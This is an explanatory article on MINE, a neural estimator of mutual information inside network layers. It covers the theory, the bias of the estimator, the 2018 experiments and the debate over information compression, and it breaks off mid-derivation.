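# Estimating mutual information in neural representations with MINE: bias, excess mutual information and the compression debate

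## What is mutual information, and why measure it inside a neural network?

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, as the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. It captures every kind of dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient captures only linear dependence. It comes from information theory, which began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and researchers now use it in fields from neuroscience to genetics.

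Over the past decade, researchers have also applied mutual information to the inside of artificial neural networks. A network passes its input, such as an image, through a series of layers, each made of units that compute a number from the numbers in the layer before. These numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form its representation of the input. Training determines what the activations encode, and the result is hard to interpret. Researchers can use mutual information to measure how much information a representation contains without first working out how that information is encoded. Calculating it requires probabilities, but researchers have only samples, often with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) proposed training a second network to estimate it, a method known as MINE. Researchers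 still disagree about how far to trust such estimates.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Take a variable A that has discrete values a with probabilities p(a). Its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

which measures how uncertain the value of A is before anyone looks. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, or 0.69, and a coin with two heads has entropy zero. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, base-2 logarithms in bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after learning B. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

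I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

For estimation another way of writing it matters more. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes its value.

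Writing out the two entropies turns H(A) − H(A|B) into Σ p(a,b) ln [p(a|b) / p(a)]. Because p(a|b) equals p(a,b) / p(b), this becomes

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) ln [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution, which describes pairs as they actually occur, and the product of the marginals, which describes pairs whose members are drawn independently. The fraction inside the logarithm, called the density ratio, is how many times more likely a pair is under the joint distribution than under independence.

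Suppose a network sees 100 pictures, 50 of cats and 50 of dogs, and one of its units switches on for 40 of the cats and 10 of the dogs. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Unit on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unit off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the unit and the animal were independent, every cell would hold 0.25. The density ratio is therefore 1.6 in the two common cells and 0.4 in the two rare ones, and the mutual information is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.19 nats. The entropies give the same figure, because seeing the unit reduces uncertainty about the animal from 0.69 nats to 0.50. Guessing from this unit gives the right animal 80% of the time, yet the unit removes only a little over a quarter of the uncertainty.

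For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. Exact answers are then rare, but one family has a simple formula. If A and B are Gaussian with correlation ρ, as Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information*,

I(A;B) = −0.5 ln(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats, 0.9 gives 0.83 and 0.99 gives 1.96, and the value grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If A and B are vectors in which each component of A correlates only with its partner in B, the contributions add up, so twenty components with ρ = 0.9 give 16.6 nats. At that value, true pairs are, in geometric mean, about 16 million times as likely under the joint distribution as under independence. Researchers often test estimators on Gaussian data like these because they know the true mutual information in advance.

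Much of the appeal of mutual information comes from a few theorems. It is zero if and only if the variables are independent. It also does not change under invertible maps, so I(A;B) = I(f(A);g(B)) when f and g are invertible. Rescaling a layer's activations, rotating them or reordering its units therefore leaves it unchanged, as does any more complicated invertible transformation. The data processing inequality covers the irreversible case. If C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), so processing B cannot add information about A.

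### Inputs, representations and labels

I(X;T) is the amount of information about the network's input X that survives in the representation T at some layer, and I(T;Y) is the amount T holds about the correct label Y. If I(T;Y) is as large as I(X;Y), the layer has kept all the input's information about the label, and any mistakes must arise in later layers. If I(X;T) drops from one layer to the next, the network is discarding detail about the input. A researcher can also replace Y with another known property of the input to test whether the representation carries information about it.

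Each layer computes its activations from the layer before it alone, so the data processing inequality applies all the way up. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, drew the consequence: information about the label that one layer loses, no later layer can recover. With T₁, T₂ and so on for successive layers,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

and I(X;T) can likewise only fall with depth. By the same theorem no layer can hold more information about the label than about the input. Estimates do not always respect these limits. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points to a published analysis of an image classifier, made with MINE, in which a late layer appeared to hold more about the label than about the input. A result like that is a sure sign of estimation error.

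In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) use the invariance of mutual information to treat a whole layer as one variable, whatever its individual units encode. But they concede that, for a deterministic rule, shuffling the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. I(T;Y) therefore doesn't measure how easily the next layer could use the information about the label. It is the same whether a layer represents the label in a single unit or in a scrambled form that only an elaborate computation could recover.

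What would a good representation look like in these terms? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, had proposed an answer long before anyone applied it to deep networks. Their example was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it keeps the words and their meaning. Compression theory of the time required an engineer to specify in advance which distortions of the signal matter. They replaced that choice with a second variable that defines relevance, such as the transcript, and looked for the representation that minimises

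I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes every nat of information that T keeps about the input, and the second rewards information about the relevant variable, weighted by β. At β = 0 the best solution maps every input to the same point, and as β grows the solution becomes arbitrarily detailed. Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this objective, called the information bottleneck, to deep networks, with the label as the relevant variable. They argued that each layer should keep what predicts the label and drop the rest.

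They also proposed judging layers by their position on the information plane, a chart with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to follow networks through training. Their main task had two classes and 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so I(X;T) can be at most ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats. I(T;Y) can be at most 0.69 nats, the information the input carries about the label. A layer that keeps every pattern distinct sits at (8.3, 0.69). A layer that kept only which side of the class boundary a pattern falls on would sit near (0.69, 0.69), and one that gives the same output for every pattern sits at the origin. Their report that layers drift leftwards for most of training started the dispute over compression.

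### Two senses of compression

"Compression" in that dispute can mean two different things. Suppose each of 512 equally likely inputs has its own dot on a large sheet of paper, and the dot's position represents the activations for that input. If the sheet shrinks to the size of a postage stamp, the dots move much closer together but none coincide, so a strong enough magnifying glass would still show which input each one belongs to. Shrinking is an invertible map, so I(X;T) is ln 512 = 6.24 nats before and after. I(X;T) also stays the same if the dots gather into four tight clumps, one per class, as long as they remain distinct within each clump. Shrinking and clumping are geometric compression. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) names neural collapse, the clustering of representations by class, as one of the most actively studied ways to capture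 it.

Information compression is a fall in I(X;T), which requires different inputs to map to the same position. If the 512 inputs map in pairs to 256 positions, an observer can no longer tell the members of a pair apart, and I(X;T) drops by ln 2, to 5.55 nats, regardless of how far apart the positions are.

Squeezing the dots together does destroy information if every activation carries a small random disturbance, or noise, because dots closer together than the size of the disturbance become hard to tell apart. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks with such noise built in and found that when I(X;T) fell during training, it fell because same-class clusters tightened. In a network without noise, an estimator with limited resolution can imitate this effect, and the oldest estimator of mutual information has that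 limitation.

### Binning and nearest neighbours

Binning divides the range of each variable into intervals, counts how many samples fall into each cell, and puts the observed frequencies into the formula for discrete variables. This works for one-dimensional variables with plenty of data. Kraskov and colleagues note that for ordinary densities the estimate converges to the true value if the number of samples grows without limit first and the bins shrink afterwards. With many dimensions, the cells far outnumber the samples. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby cut each unit's range into 30 bins, which for a layer of ten units makes about 6 × 10¹⁴ cells. They could enumerate all 4,096 possible inputs, but a researcher who has only samples from an unknown distribution will find nearly every one alone in its cell. With N samples, each pair of values then has frequency 1/N, as does each value in the pair,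 and the formula gives ln N even if the variables are independent. Coarser bins cause the opposite error, and if every sample falls in one cell the estimate is zero. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) states that the number of samples must be much larger than the ratio of the data's range to its finest feature, raised to the power of the total number of dimensions. For a ratio of ten and ten dimensions, that means far more than ten billion samples.

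Bin width also determines which kind of compression an analyst sees. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four classes. Bins finer than the gaps between points give an estimate of I(X;T) near ln 512, or 6.24 nats. If each bin contains one whole cluster, the estimate is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and if one bin contains every point, it is zero. Shrinking the representation has the same effect as widening the bins, so a binned estimate can fall steadily while the points stay distinct and the true value does not change.

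Nearest-neighbour estimators do not use a fixed grid. The version by Kraskov and colleagues finds the distance from each sample pair to its k-th nearest neighbour, treating two pairs as close only if they are close in both A and B. It then counts the samples within that distance in A alone, n_A, and in B alone, n_B. Apart from corrections for small counts, the estimate is the average of ln [kN / (n_A n_B)], where N is the number of samples. If the variables are independent, many samples are close in A but not in B, so n_A n_B is near kN and the logarithm is near zero. If B follows closely from A, samples that are close in one are also close in the other, so both counts stay near k and the estimate rises towards ln(N/k).

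The estimate cannot rise much further, because the formula would need on the order of ten million samples, even with k = 1, to return the 16.6 nats of the twenty-dimensional Gaussian example. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that the number of samples these methods require grows exponentially with the true mutual information. They attribute this to the assumption that the density is constant within each neighbourhood. Under strong dependence, the samples lie along a thin ridge, and a box around a few of them is mostly empty. The assumption is also less accurate in high dimensions, where even the closest neighbour is far away and the box covers regions of very different density. Dimensions that carry no signal make the estimate worse still, because they affect which samples count as neighbours. According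 to Abdelaleem and colleagues, traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total.

*On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) shows the pattern in a benchmark on Gaussian data. In the "sparse" case, only a few dimensions interact.

| Gaussian data | Nearest neighbour | MINE | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dimensions, dense | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
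| 25 dimensions, dense | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| 50 dimensions, dense | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| 25 dimensions, sparse | 0.18 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

The nearest-neighbour method underestimates mutual information by roughly a fifth because of high dimension alone, and by more than four fifths when the signal is hidden among irrelevant dimensions. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that the method was accurate in 17 of 40 benchmark tests, too low in 23 and too high in none, so a low estimate from it is weak evidence that two variables are unrelated.

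MINE does better in every row of the table except the first, though it also underestimates the true value. In their own test, Belghazi and colleagues found that both methods were indistinguishable from the exact answer on a single pair of Gaussian variables, but MINE was clearly more accurate on twenty-dimensional ones. *Beyond Normal* (2023), a benchmark of forty tasks, likewise finds that neural estimators do better when only a few of many dimensions interact, but it also warns that tests on Gaussian data make existing estimators look better than they are. MINE needs neither a grid nor a distance between samples, because it trains a network to score how much more likely a pair is to be real than shuffled.

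## How does MINE estimate mutual information?

Mutual information is the average of the log density ratio over true pairs. Because the ratios are unknown, Belghazi and colleagues train a network to estimate them. The network, called the critic here and the statistics network in their paper, takes a pair (a, b) and returns a single number, the score g(a, b). Its training objective is a formula that Donsker and Varadhan derived decades earlier in work on Markov processes. The formula's value never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it when the scores are the log density ratios.

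### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Write p for the joint distribution of A and B, and q for the product of their marginals, so that I(A;B) = D(p‖q). Let E_p be the mean over true pairs and E_q the mean over independent pairs. Then for any critic g with finite means,

I(A;B) ≥ E_p[g] − ln E_q[exp(g)].

The proof takes a few lines. Use the critic to reweight the independent pairs: multiply q by exp(g), and divide by Z = E_q[exp(g)] so that the probabilities still add up to one. Call the result r. Since r/q = exp(g)/Z, the right-hand side of the bound is E_p[ln(r/q)]. Subtracting it from the mutual information, which is E_p[ln(p/q)], leaves

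I(A;B) − (E_p[g] − ln Z) = E_p[ln(p/r)] = D(p‖r).

A divergence is never negative, so the bound holds. The proof also gives the exact size of the shortfall, which is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that the critic implies. The shortfall is zero only if r = p, and that requires

g(a, b) = ln [p(a, b) / q(a, b)] + C

for some constant C. Any constant will do, because adding C to every score adds C to both terms of the bound.

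Fleuret (2019), in *Mutual Information estimator*, a set of lecture slides, reaches the same critic by calculus for a finite number of outcomes. Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to the score of outcome j to zero gives

p_j = q_j exp(g_j) / Σ q_i exp(g_i),

so no further change to the scores helps once the reweighted probability of every outcome matches its true probability.

The network unit that switches on for 40 of 50 cats and 10 of 50 dogs makes a convenient test. Its mutual information with the animal is 0.19 nats. True pairs fall in the two common cells of the table (on for a cat, off for a dog) 80% of the time, and independent pairs do so 50% of the time. Here is the bound for five critics:

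| Score in common cells | Score in rare cells | Mean over true pairs | Log of mean exp over independent pairs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5.47 | 4.08 | 5.19 | 5.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.80 | 2.31 | −0.51 |

The third critic is the log density ratio, and the fourth is the same critic with 5 added to every score. The last critic separates the cells in the right direction but far too strongly. It implies that the unit and the animal agree 99.8% of the time, and its bound is worse than that of a critic that gives every pair the same score.

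### The training procedure

Nobody can try every possible critic, so Belghazi and colleagues restrict the search to the functions that one neural network can compute and improve its parameters by gradient ascent. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of b true pairs from the data, such as b inputs with their activations at some layer.
2. Make b independent pairs by shuffling the second members of the pairs among the first.
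3. Score all 2b pairs, and compute the mean score of the true pairs minus the log of the mean of exp(score) over the shuffled ones.
4. Move the critic's parameters a small step in the direction that increases this value.

The rounds continue until the value levels off. Shuffling works because it keeps each variable's distribution and breaks only the link between the two. However, a random shuffle leaves one pair in place on average, so in a batch of 100, 1% of the supposedly independent pairs are still matched. Fleuret shuffles the whole data set before each pass, which leaves an average of one matched pair among thousands.

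Formally, MINE's estimate is the highest value of the bound that any setting of the critic's parameters achieves on the sample. Researchers can also freeze the trained critic and compute the bound on fresh pairs, which gives a held-out estimate.

Fleuret's slides include runs where the true mutual information is known. In one, A is a handwritten 4, 5, 8 or 9 from the MNIST dataset, and B is another image of the same digit. The two images share nothing except the digit, so their mutual information is the entropy of the digit, 1.39 nats. His critic processes each image with separate convolutional layers, joins the two outputs and reduces them to a score. The estimate on the training data was 0.28 nats after one pass through the data, 1.21 after ten and 1.33 after fifty. On test images it was 1.44, slightly above the true value.

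A harder run used pairs of sequences whose only link was that the height of a peak in one matched the distance between two peaks in the other. With sixteen possible heights, the true mutual information was 2.77 nats. The estimate stayed near zero for the first three passes through the training data. After two hundred passes, it had reached only 2.42 on the training data and 2.48 on test data. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the sequences were unrelated. When Fleuret made the two sequences independent, the estimate stayed at zero.

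MINE's estimate is based on a lower bound but can still exceed the true value, as it did for the test digits, because the bound holds for exact means and a sample gives only approximations of them. Tsur, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces*, therefore state the lower-bound property for the limit of infinitely many samples. They infer that MINE will seldom overestimate, but the theorem supports this only when the sample is large enough for both means to be accurate.

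### The biased gradient and two remedies

With exact means, the gradient of the bound with respect to the critic's parameters is

E_p[∇g] − E_q[exp(g) ∇g] / E_q[exp(g)].

The first term raises the scores of true pairs. The second lowers the scores of independent pairs, weighting each by exp(g), so the independent pairs with the highest scores have the most influence. In practice, each mean comes from a minibatch, which introduces a bias because the average of a ratio over many batches does not generally equal the ratio of the averages.

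With a single independent pair per batch, exp(g) cancels from the ratio, and every independent pair gets the same weight whatever its score. Larger batches reduce this problem but do not remove it. Suppose 10% of independent pairs have exp(g) = 9 and the other 90% have exp(g) = 1/9, which makes the mean 1. The high-scoring pairs should receive 90% of the total weight, but in batches of ten they receive only 60% on average, mainly because about a third of the batches contain none of them. The weights within each batch must add up to one, so the other batches cannot compensate.

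Belghazi and colleagues keep the numerator from the current batch but replace the denominator with an exponential moving average, a running mean over batches that gives older ones less weight. In the example, a running mean that has settled at 1 restores the average weight to 0.9, because a batch with two high-scoring pairs can now contribute twice as much as a batch with one. The running mean lags slightly behind the critic, which changes at every step. If the learning rate is small, the critic hardly changes over the batches that dominate the mean, and they note that the bias can then become arbitrarily small. They found that the correction improved MINE's performance overall. However, it affects only how the critic learns, and the final estimate has other biases.

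The other remedy is to get rid of the logarithm. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x/e, with equality at x = e. Putting E_q[exp(g)] in place of x turns the Donsker-Varadhan bound into

I(A;B) ≥ E_p[g] − E_q[exp(g − 1)].

Belghazi and colleagues call the estimator based on this bound MINE-f, while other papers call it NWJ, after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. Both terms are now plain means, so minibatches give unbiased gradients, but the bound is looser unless the critic satisfies E_q[exp(g)] = e. For the cats and dogs, scores of 1 and −1 give 0.03 nats instead of 0.17. The log density ratio gives −0.18, and the bound returns the correct 0.19 only if we add 1 to each score. The best critic for NWJ is therefore unique and equals the log density ratio plus one.

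Choi and Lee (2020), in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, examined what MINE's free constant does during training. They paired a variable that takes N equally likely values with itself, so that the true mutual information was ln N. With batches of 100, MINE's estimate stabilized, but its two terms kept drifting in parallel because nothing in the objective fixes the constant. NWJ's terms did not drift at that batch size, but with batches of 32 both estimates diverged and the NWJ critic's outputs exploded. To stop MINE's drift, Choi and Lee subtract a penalty, λ(ln E_q[exp(g)] − C*)², from its objective, where C* is any chosen constant, such as zero. They prove that the maximum still equals the mutual information, since the penalty only selects one of the many equally good critics.

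### A worked example with Gaussian variables

For two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, dividing the joint density by the product of the marginals and taking the logarithm gives the best critic explicitly:

g(a, b) = −0.5 ln(1 − ρ²) + [2ρab − ρ²(a² + b²)] / [2(1 − ρ²)].

Over true pairs, ab has mean ρ, while a² and b² each have mean 1, so the bracket on the right averages 2ρ² − 2ρ² = 0. The mean score is then −0.5 ln(1 − ρ²), the known mutual information. exp(g) is the density ratio, which has mean 1 over independent pairs, so the second term of the bound is zero.

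At ρ = 0.9 the critic becomes

g(a, b) = 0.83 + 4.74ab − 2.13(a² + b²).

The pair (1, 1) scores 1.30, which means it is 3.7 times as likely under the joint distribution as under independence. The pair (1, −1) scores −8.17, which means it is about 1/3,500 as likely under the joint distribution as under independence.

Now take four made-up true pairs and shift the second members up by one place, moving the top one to the bottom, to make four shuffled pairs:

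| True pair | Score | Shuffled pair | Score | exp(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.0, −0.8) | 1.12 | (−1.0, 0.1) | −1.80 | 0.17 |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.63 | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.82 | (0.5, 1.4) | −0.56 | 0.57 |
| (1.2, 1.4) | 1.54 | (1.2, −0.8) | −8.15 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 1.03 | | | 0.51 |

The bound comes to 1.03 − ln 0.51 = 1.70 nats, about twice the true 0.83. Shifting the second members the other way gives shuffled pairs whose mean exp(score) is 0.83, which lowers the estimate by nearly half a nat, to 1.22. Because the critic is perfect, all of the error comes from having only four pairs. With real data the critic is imperfect too, because the network has to learn the quadratic scoring formula from samples alone.

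### The 2018 experiments

Belghazi and colleagues compared estimators on Gaussian data of this kind, and MINE beat the nearest-neighbour estimator in twenty dimensions. The best critic for these data is a sum of twenty copies of the formula above, one for each pair of correlated components. MINE also came closer to the exact answer than MINE-f, as MINE-f's looser bound would suggest.

They also tried B = f(A) + noise, where A lay between −1 and 1 and f was the identity, the cube or the sine. They reported that MINE's estimates depended on the amount of noise but not on the choice of f, and they counted this as a success. That is questionable, because the true mutual information depends on f. Cubing numbers between −1 and 1 pushes most of them towards zero, where the noise more easily hides the differences between them. When the noise is small, this lowers the mutual information by about 0.9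 nats per dimension, so an estimator that gave identical answers for the identity and the cube would be wrong about at least one of them.

The other experiments used MINE as part of a training objective. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Generators often end up producing only a few kinds of image, which is called mode collapse. To counter this, Belghazi and colleagues set aside some of the random numbers as a code and rewarded the generator for high mutual information between the code and the image, as estimated by MINE. A generator that produces much the same image for every code gets little reward. Because mutual information has no upper limit, this reward could have outweighed the rest of the training objective, so they limited its gradient to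 the size of the discriminator's gradient.

They tested this on stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three random digits, for 1,000 possible combinations. They used a separate classifier to count how many of these appeared among 26,000 generated images.

| Method | Combinations produced (of 1,000) | Divergence from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| ALI | 16 | 5.40 |
| Unrolled GAN | 48.7 | 4.32 |
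| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | 2.95 |
| PacGAN | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| GAN with MINE | 1,000 | 0.05 |

MINE achieved a perfect result, but so did PacGAN, which shows the discriminator several images at a time and does not estimate mutual information.

The last experiment is closest to the questions about compression. Belghazi and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST digits, without access to the layout of the pixels, and penalized I(X;T) as in the information bottleneck, using MINE to estimate it. An earlier method, the deep variational bottleneck, needs an explicit formula for the distribution of T given X, so its inventors added Gaussian noise to the representation. MINE needs only samples, so Belghazi and colleagues could add the noise to the image itself and let the network transform it.

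| Method | Test error, mean of ten runs |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.38% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
| Deep variational bottleneck | 1.13% |
| Deep variational bottleneck with noise added to the input | 1.06% |
| MINE, Gaussian noise in the representation | 1.11% |
| MINE, noise added to the input | 1.01% |

The main comparison is 1.01% against 1.13%, but much of that gap comes from the noise. When both methods add noise to the input, the difference is 0.05 percentage points, or five of the 10,000 test images. With Gaussian noise in the representation, it is 0.02 points.

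Good results in these applications are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because nobody knew the true mutual information and training needs only a useful gradient. If the means are accurate, raising a lower bound on mutual information guarantees at least that much of it. The bottleneck penalty has a theoretical weakness because it pushes the bound down instead, and the bound can fall when the critic gets worse, even if the representation keeps just as much information as before.

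### What the theorems guarantee

Belghazi and colleagues prove that MINE is strongly consistent. For any tolerance ε, there exist a critic network and a number N such that, with N or more samples, the estimate is within ε of the true mutual information with probability one. The proof combines two lemmas. The first shows that some network's best attainable bound is within ε/2 of the true value, because large enough networks can approximate any reasonable function, including the log density ratio. The second shows that, for this network, the sample means converge for all parameter settings at once as the sample grows, so the estimate comes within ε/2 of the best attainable bound.

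The theorem does not identify the network or give the value of N. It also defines the estimate as the maximum over all parameter settings, but gradient ascent may stop well short of that maximum, as in the first few passes of Fleuret's run with sequences. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate when an analyst trains one fixed-size critic on a few thousand samples.

A further theorem in the paper addresses the sample size. Suppose that the critic has d parameters whose norm is at most K, that its scores lie between −M and M, and that they change by at most L times any change in the parameters. According to the theorem, the estimate is within ε of the best value attainable by that network, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples n satisfies

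n ≥ 2M² [d ln(16KL√d / ε) + 2dM + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

Even as published, this requirement is too demanding to guide an experiment. A small critic with 10,000 parameters, scores limited to M = 5 and KL = 1 would need about a billion samples for an accuracy of 0.1 nats. The requirement does appear to grow manageably with M, which enters the formula only as a square, or as a cube in the term that contains 2dM.

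The theorem is wrong on this point, and McAllester and Stratos (2018) traced the error to one step of the proof in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate a mean, and this number grows with the square of the range of the quantity averaged. The scores g lie between −M and M, so their range is 2M. Belghazi and colleagues also used this range for the second term of the bound, which averages exp(g). The correct range for that term is e^M − e^−M, which also appears in the error bounds for MINE and NWJ in *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information* (2020). It is about 148 rather than 10 when M = 5, and about 22,000 rather than 20 when M = 10. The corrected sample requirement therefore grows exponentially with M.

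Keeping M small limits how large an estimate MINE can return. If every score lies between −M and M, the first term of the bound is at most M and the log term is at least −M, so the estimate can't exceed 2M. Two twenty-dimensional Gaussians with correlation 0.9 share 16.6 nats, so a critic needs M of at least 8.3 to return that value. The range of exp(g) is then about 4,000. The number of samples in Hoeffding's inequality depends on the square of this range, which is about 16 million. MINE therefore needs many samples to measure strong dependence, as do the nearest-neighbour estimators it improved on.

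Neither theorem relates the error to the size of the network. Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, supplied that link for critics with a single hidden layer of k neurons. Their bound on the expected error is, apart from logarithmic factors, a constant times

k^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2).

MINE's error has two parts: the approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows, and the error from having only n samples. If the network's size k increases in proportion to n, the total falls as n^(−1/2), so four times as many samples halve it. Provably, no estimator of the Kullback-Leibler divergence can achieve a faster rate across the whole class of distributions considered. For MINE, the constant multiplying this rate grows as e^(2M), so the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows as e^(4M). These are upper limits on MINE's error, and a particular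 data set may need far fewer samples.

The fast rate also requires the variables to lie in a bounded region and the log density ratio to be smooth, with more derivatives required as the dimension rises. When the two variables have 100 dimensions in total, Sreekumar and Goldfeld's sufficient condition requires 53 derivatives. Researchers most often test MINE on Gaussian variables, which are smooth enough but unbounded, so the fast rate is not guaranteed for them. Their guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of n, although certain other unbounded distributions allow a rate of n^(−1/3). Like Belghazi and colleagues, Sreekumar and Goldfeld assume that training finds the best critic the network can represent, so their analysis leaves out the error from imperfect training.

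## Why are MINE's estimates biased?

MINE can err in either direction. In Fleuret's test with pairs of digits, the estimate was far too low early in training and ended slightly above the true value on test images. To separate the causes, write B(g) for the Donsker-Varadhan bound of a critic g with exact means, and B̂(g) for the same formula with means over a finite sample. The error is then

B̂(g) − I(A;B) = [B(g) − I(A;B)] + [B̂(g) − B(g)].

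The first bracket measures how loose the bound is. It equals −D(p‖r), where r is the joint distribution the critic implies, so it is never positive and can only lower the estimate. The second bracket is the error from using sample means instead of exact ones. It can have either sign in a single sample, but two effects raise it on average. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample mean, and that logarithm is too low on average. Also, if researchers score the critic on its own training data, training has already fitted the scores to those pairs.

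### A loose bound

Belghazi and colleagues note that the bound holds for any family of critics but is tight only if the family is large enough. For two Gaussian variables a and b with correlation 0.9, the best critic combines the product ab with the squares a² and b². If the network could compute only multiples of the product, g = s·ab, the bound would be 0.9s + 0.5 ln(1 − s²). Its maximum is 0.32 nats, at s = 0.59, which is well under half of the true mutual information of 0.83 nats, and more data would not raise it.

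A network that could represent the best critic may also fail to learn it. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) tested this on twenty-dimensional Gaussian data, and again after cubing every component of B. Here the cube is applied after the noise and is invertible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. Song and Ermon trained a critic to classify pairs as true or shuffled, then put its scores into MINE's formula.

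| True value (nats) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of bias, Gaussian data | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Size of bias, cubed data | 0.71 | 1.29 | 1.82 | 2.35 | 2.81 |

The network saw fresh samples at every step, so it had nothing to memorise, and a perfect critic would have the same sampling error on both data sets. The extra error on the cubed data must therefore have arisen because the critic had not learned the harder function in its 4,000 steps at each level. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that related estimators recovered most of the information in cubed Gaussian data after enough training, though they still slightly underestimated it when the true value was low.

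### The log of a sample mean

Let μ be the exact mean of exp(g) over independent pairs, and m its mean over a sample of n such pairs. If m is close to μ,

ln m ≈ ln μ + (m − μ)/μ − (m − μ)²/(2μ²).

Averaged over many samples, the middle term vanishes and (m − μ)² becomes Var(exp g)/n. The logarithm is therefore too low on average, and MINE's estimate too high, by about

Var(exp g) / (2n (E_q[exp g])²).

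The direction of the bias follows from Jensen's inequality and does not depend on the approximation. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of gradient bias, that exp(g) is 9 for 10% of independent pairs and 1/9 for the rest. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 7.1, so with 100 pairs the estimate is about 0.04 nats too high. With ten pairs the formula gives 0.36, but the exact figure is 0.57, because the approximation is inaccurate when m fluctuates that much.

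For Gaussian data and the best critic, Var(exp g) equals e^(2I) − 1, where I is the true mutual information. When I is 2 nats, 1,000 pairs are enough to keep the error below 0.03. When I is 4 nats, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 15,000 pairs. Song and Ermon proved that this variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information for any data.

MINE's estimate is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound. On fresh pairs it averages I(A;B) − D(p‖r) plus the error from the logarithm. If the critic is good, that error can be larger than D(p‖r), which puts the average above I(A;B). *Neural Mutual Information Estimation for Channel Coding* (Fritschek, Schaefer and Wunder, 2020) describes MINE's sample estimate as neither a lower nor an upper bound. NWJ has no logarithm, so on fresh pairs its average never exceeds the true value, although a single estimate still can.

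Averaging the estimates from many batches does not remove the bias, because each estimate contains the logarithm of a mean over a small sample. In the example, the average over a thousand batches of ten pairs would still be 0.57 nats too high. Taking a single logarithm of the mean over all 10,000 pairs would give an estimate that is off by less than 0.001 nats.

A shuffle that leaves true pairs intact lowers the estimate instead. With the best critic, one true pair left among n shuffled ones raises their mean exp(g) by Var(exp g)/n on average. This lowers the estimate by about twice as much as the logarithm raises it. Shifting the second members by one place avoids the problem because it breaks every pair.

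*ML-PWS* (2025), a paper on measuring mutual information between experimental time series, notes that noise in the sample mean also affects the gradients, so training becomes unstable if the sample is too small.

### Memorised pairs

Suppose that A and B are independent and that a researcher has n training pairs, all with distinct values. A large enough critic can still give each of the n true pairs a score of c and every other pairing a score of 0. The mean over true pairs is c. Of the n² possible pairings, n have exp(g) = e^c and the rest have exp(g) = 1, so the bound over all of them is

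c − ln [(e^c + n − 1) / n] = ln n − ln [1 + (n − 1)e^(−c)].

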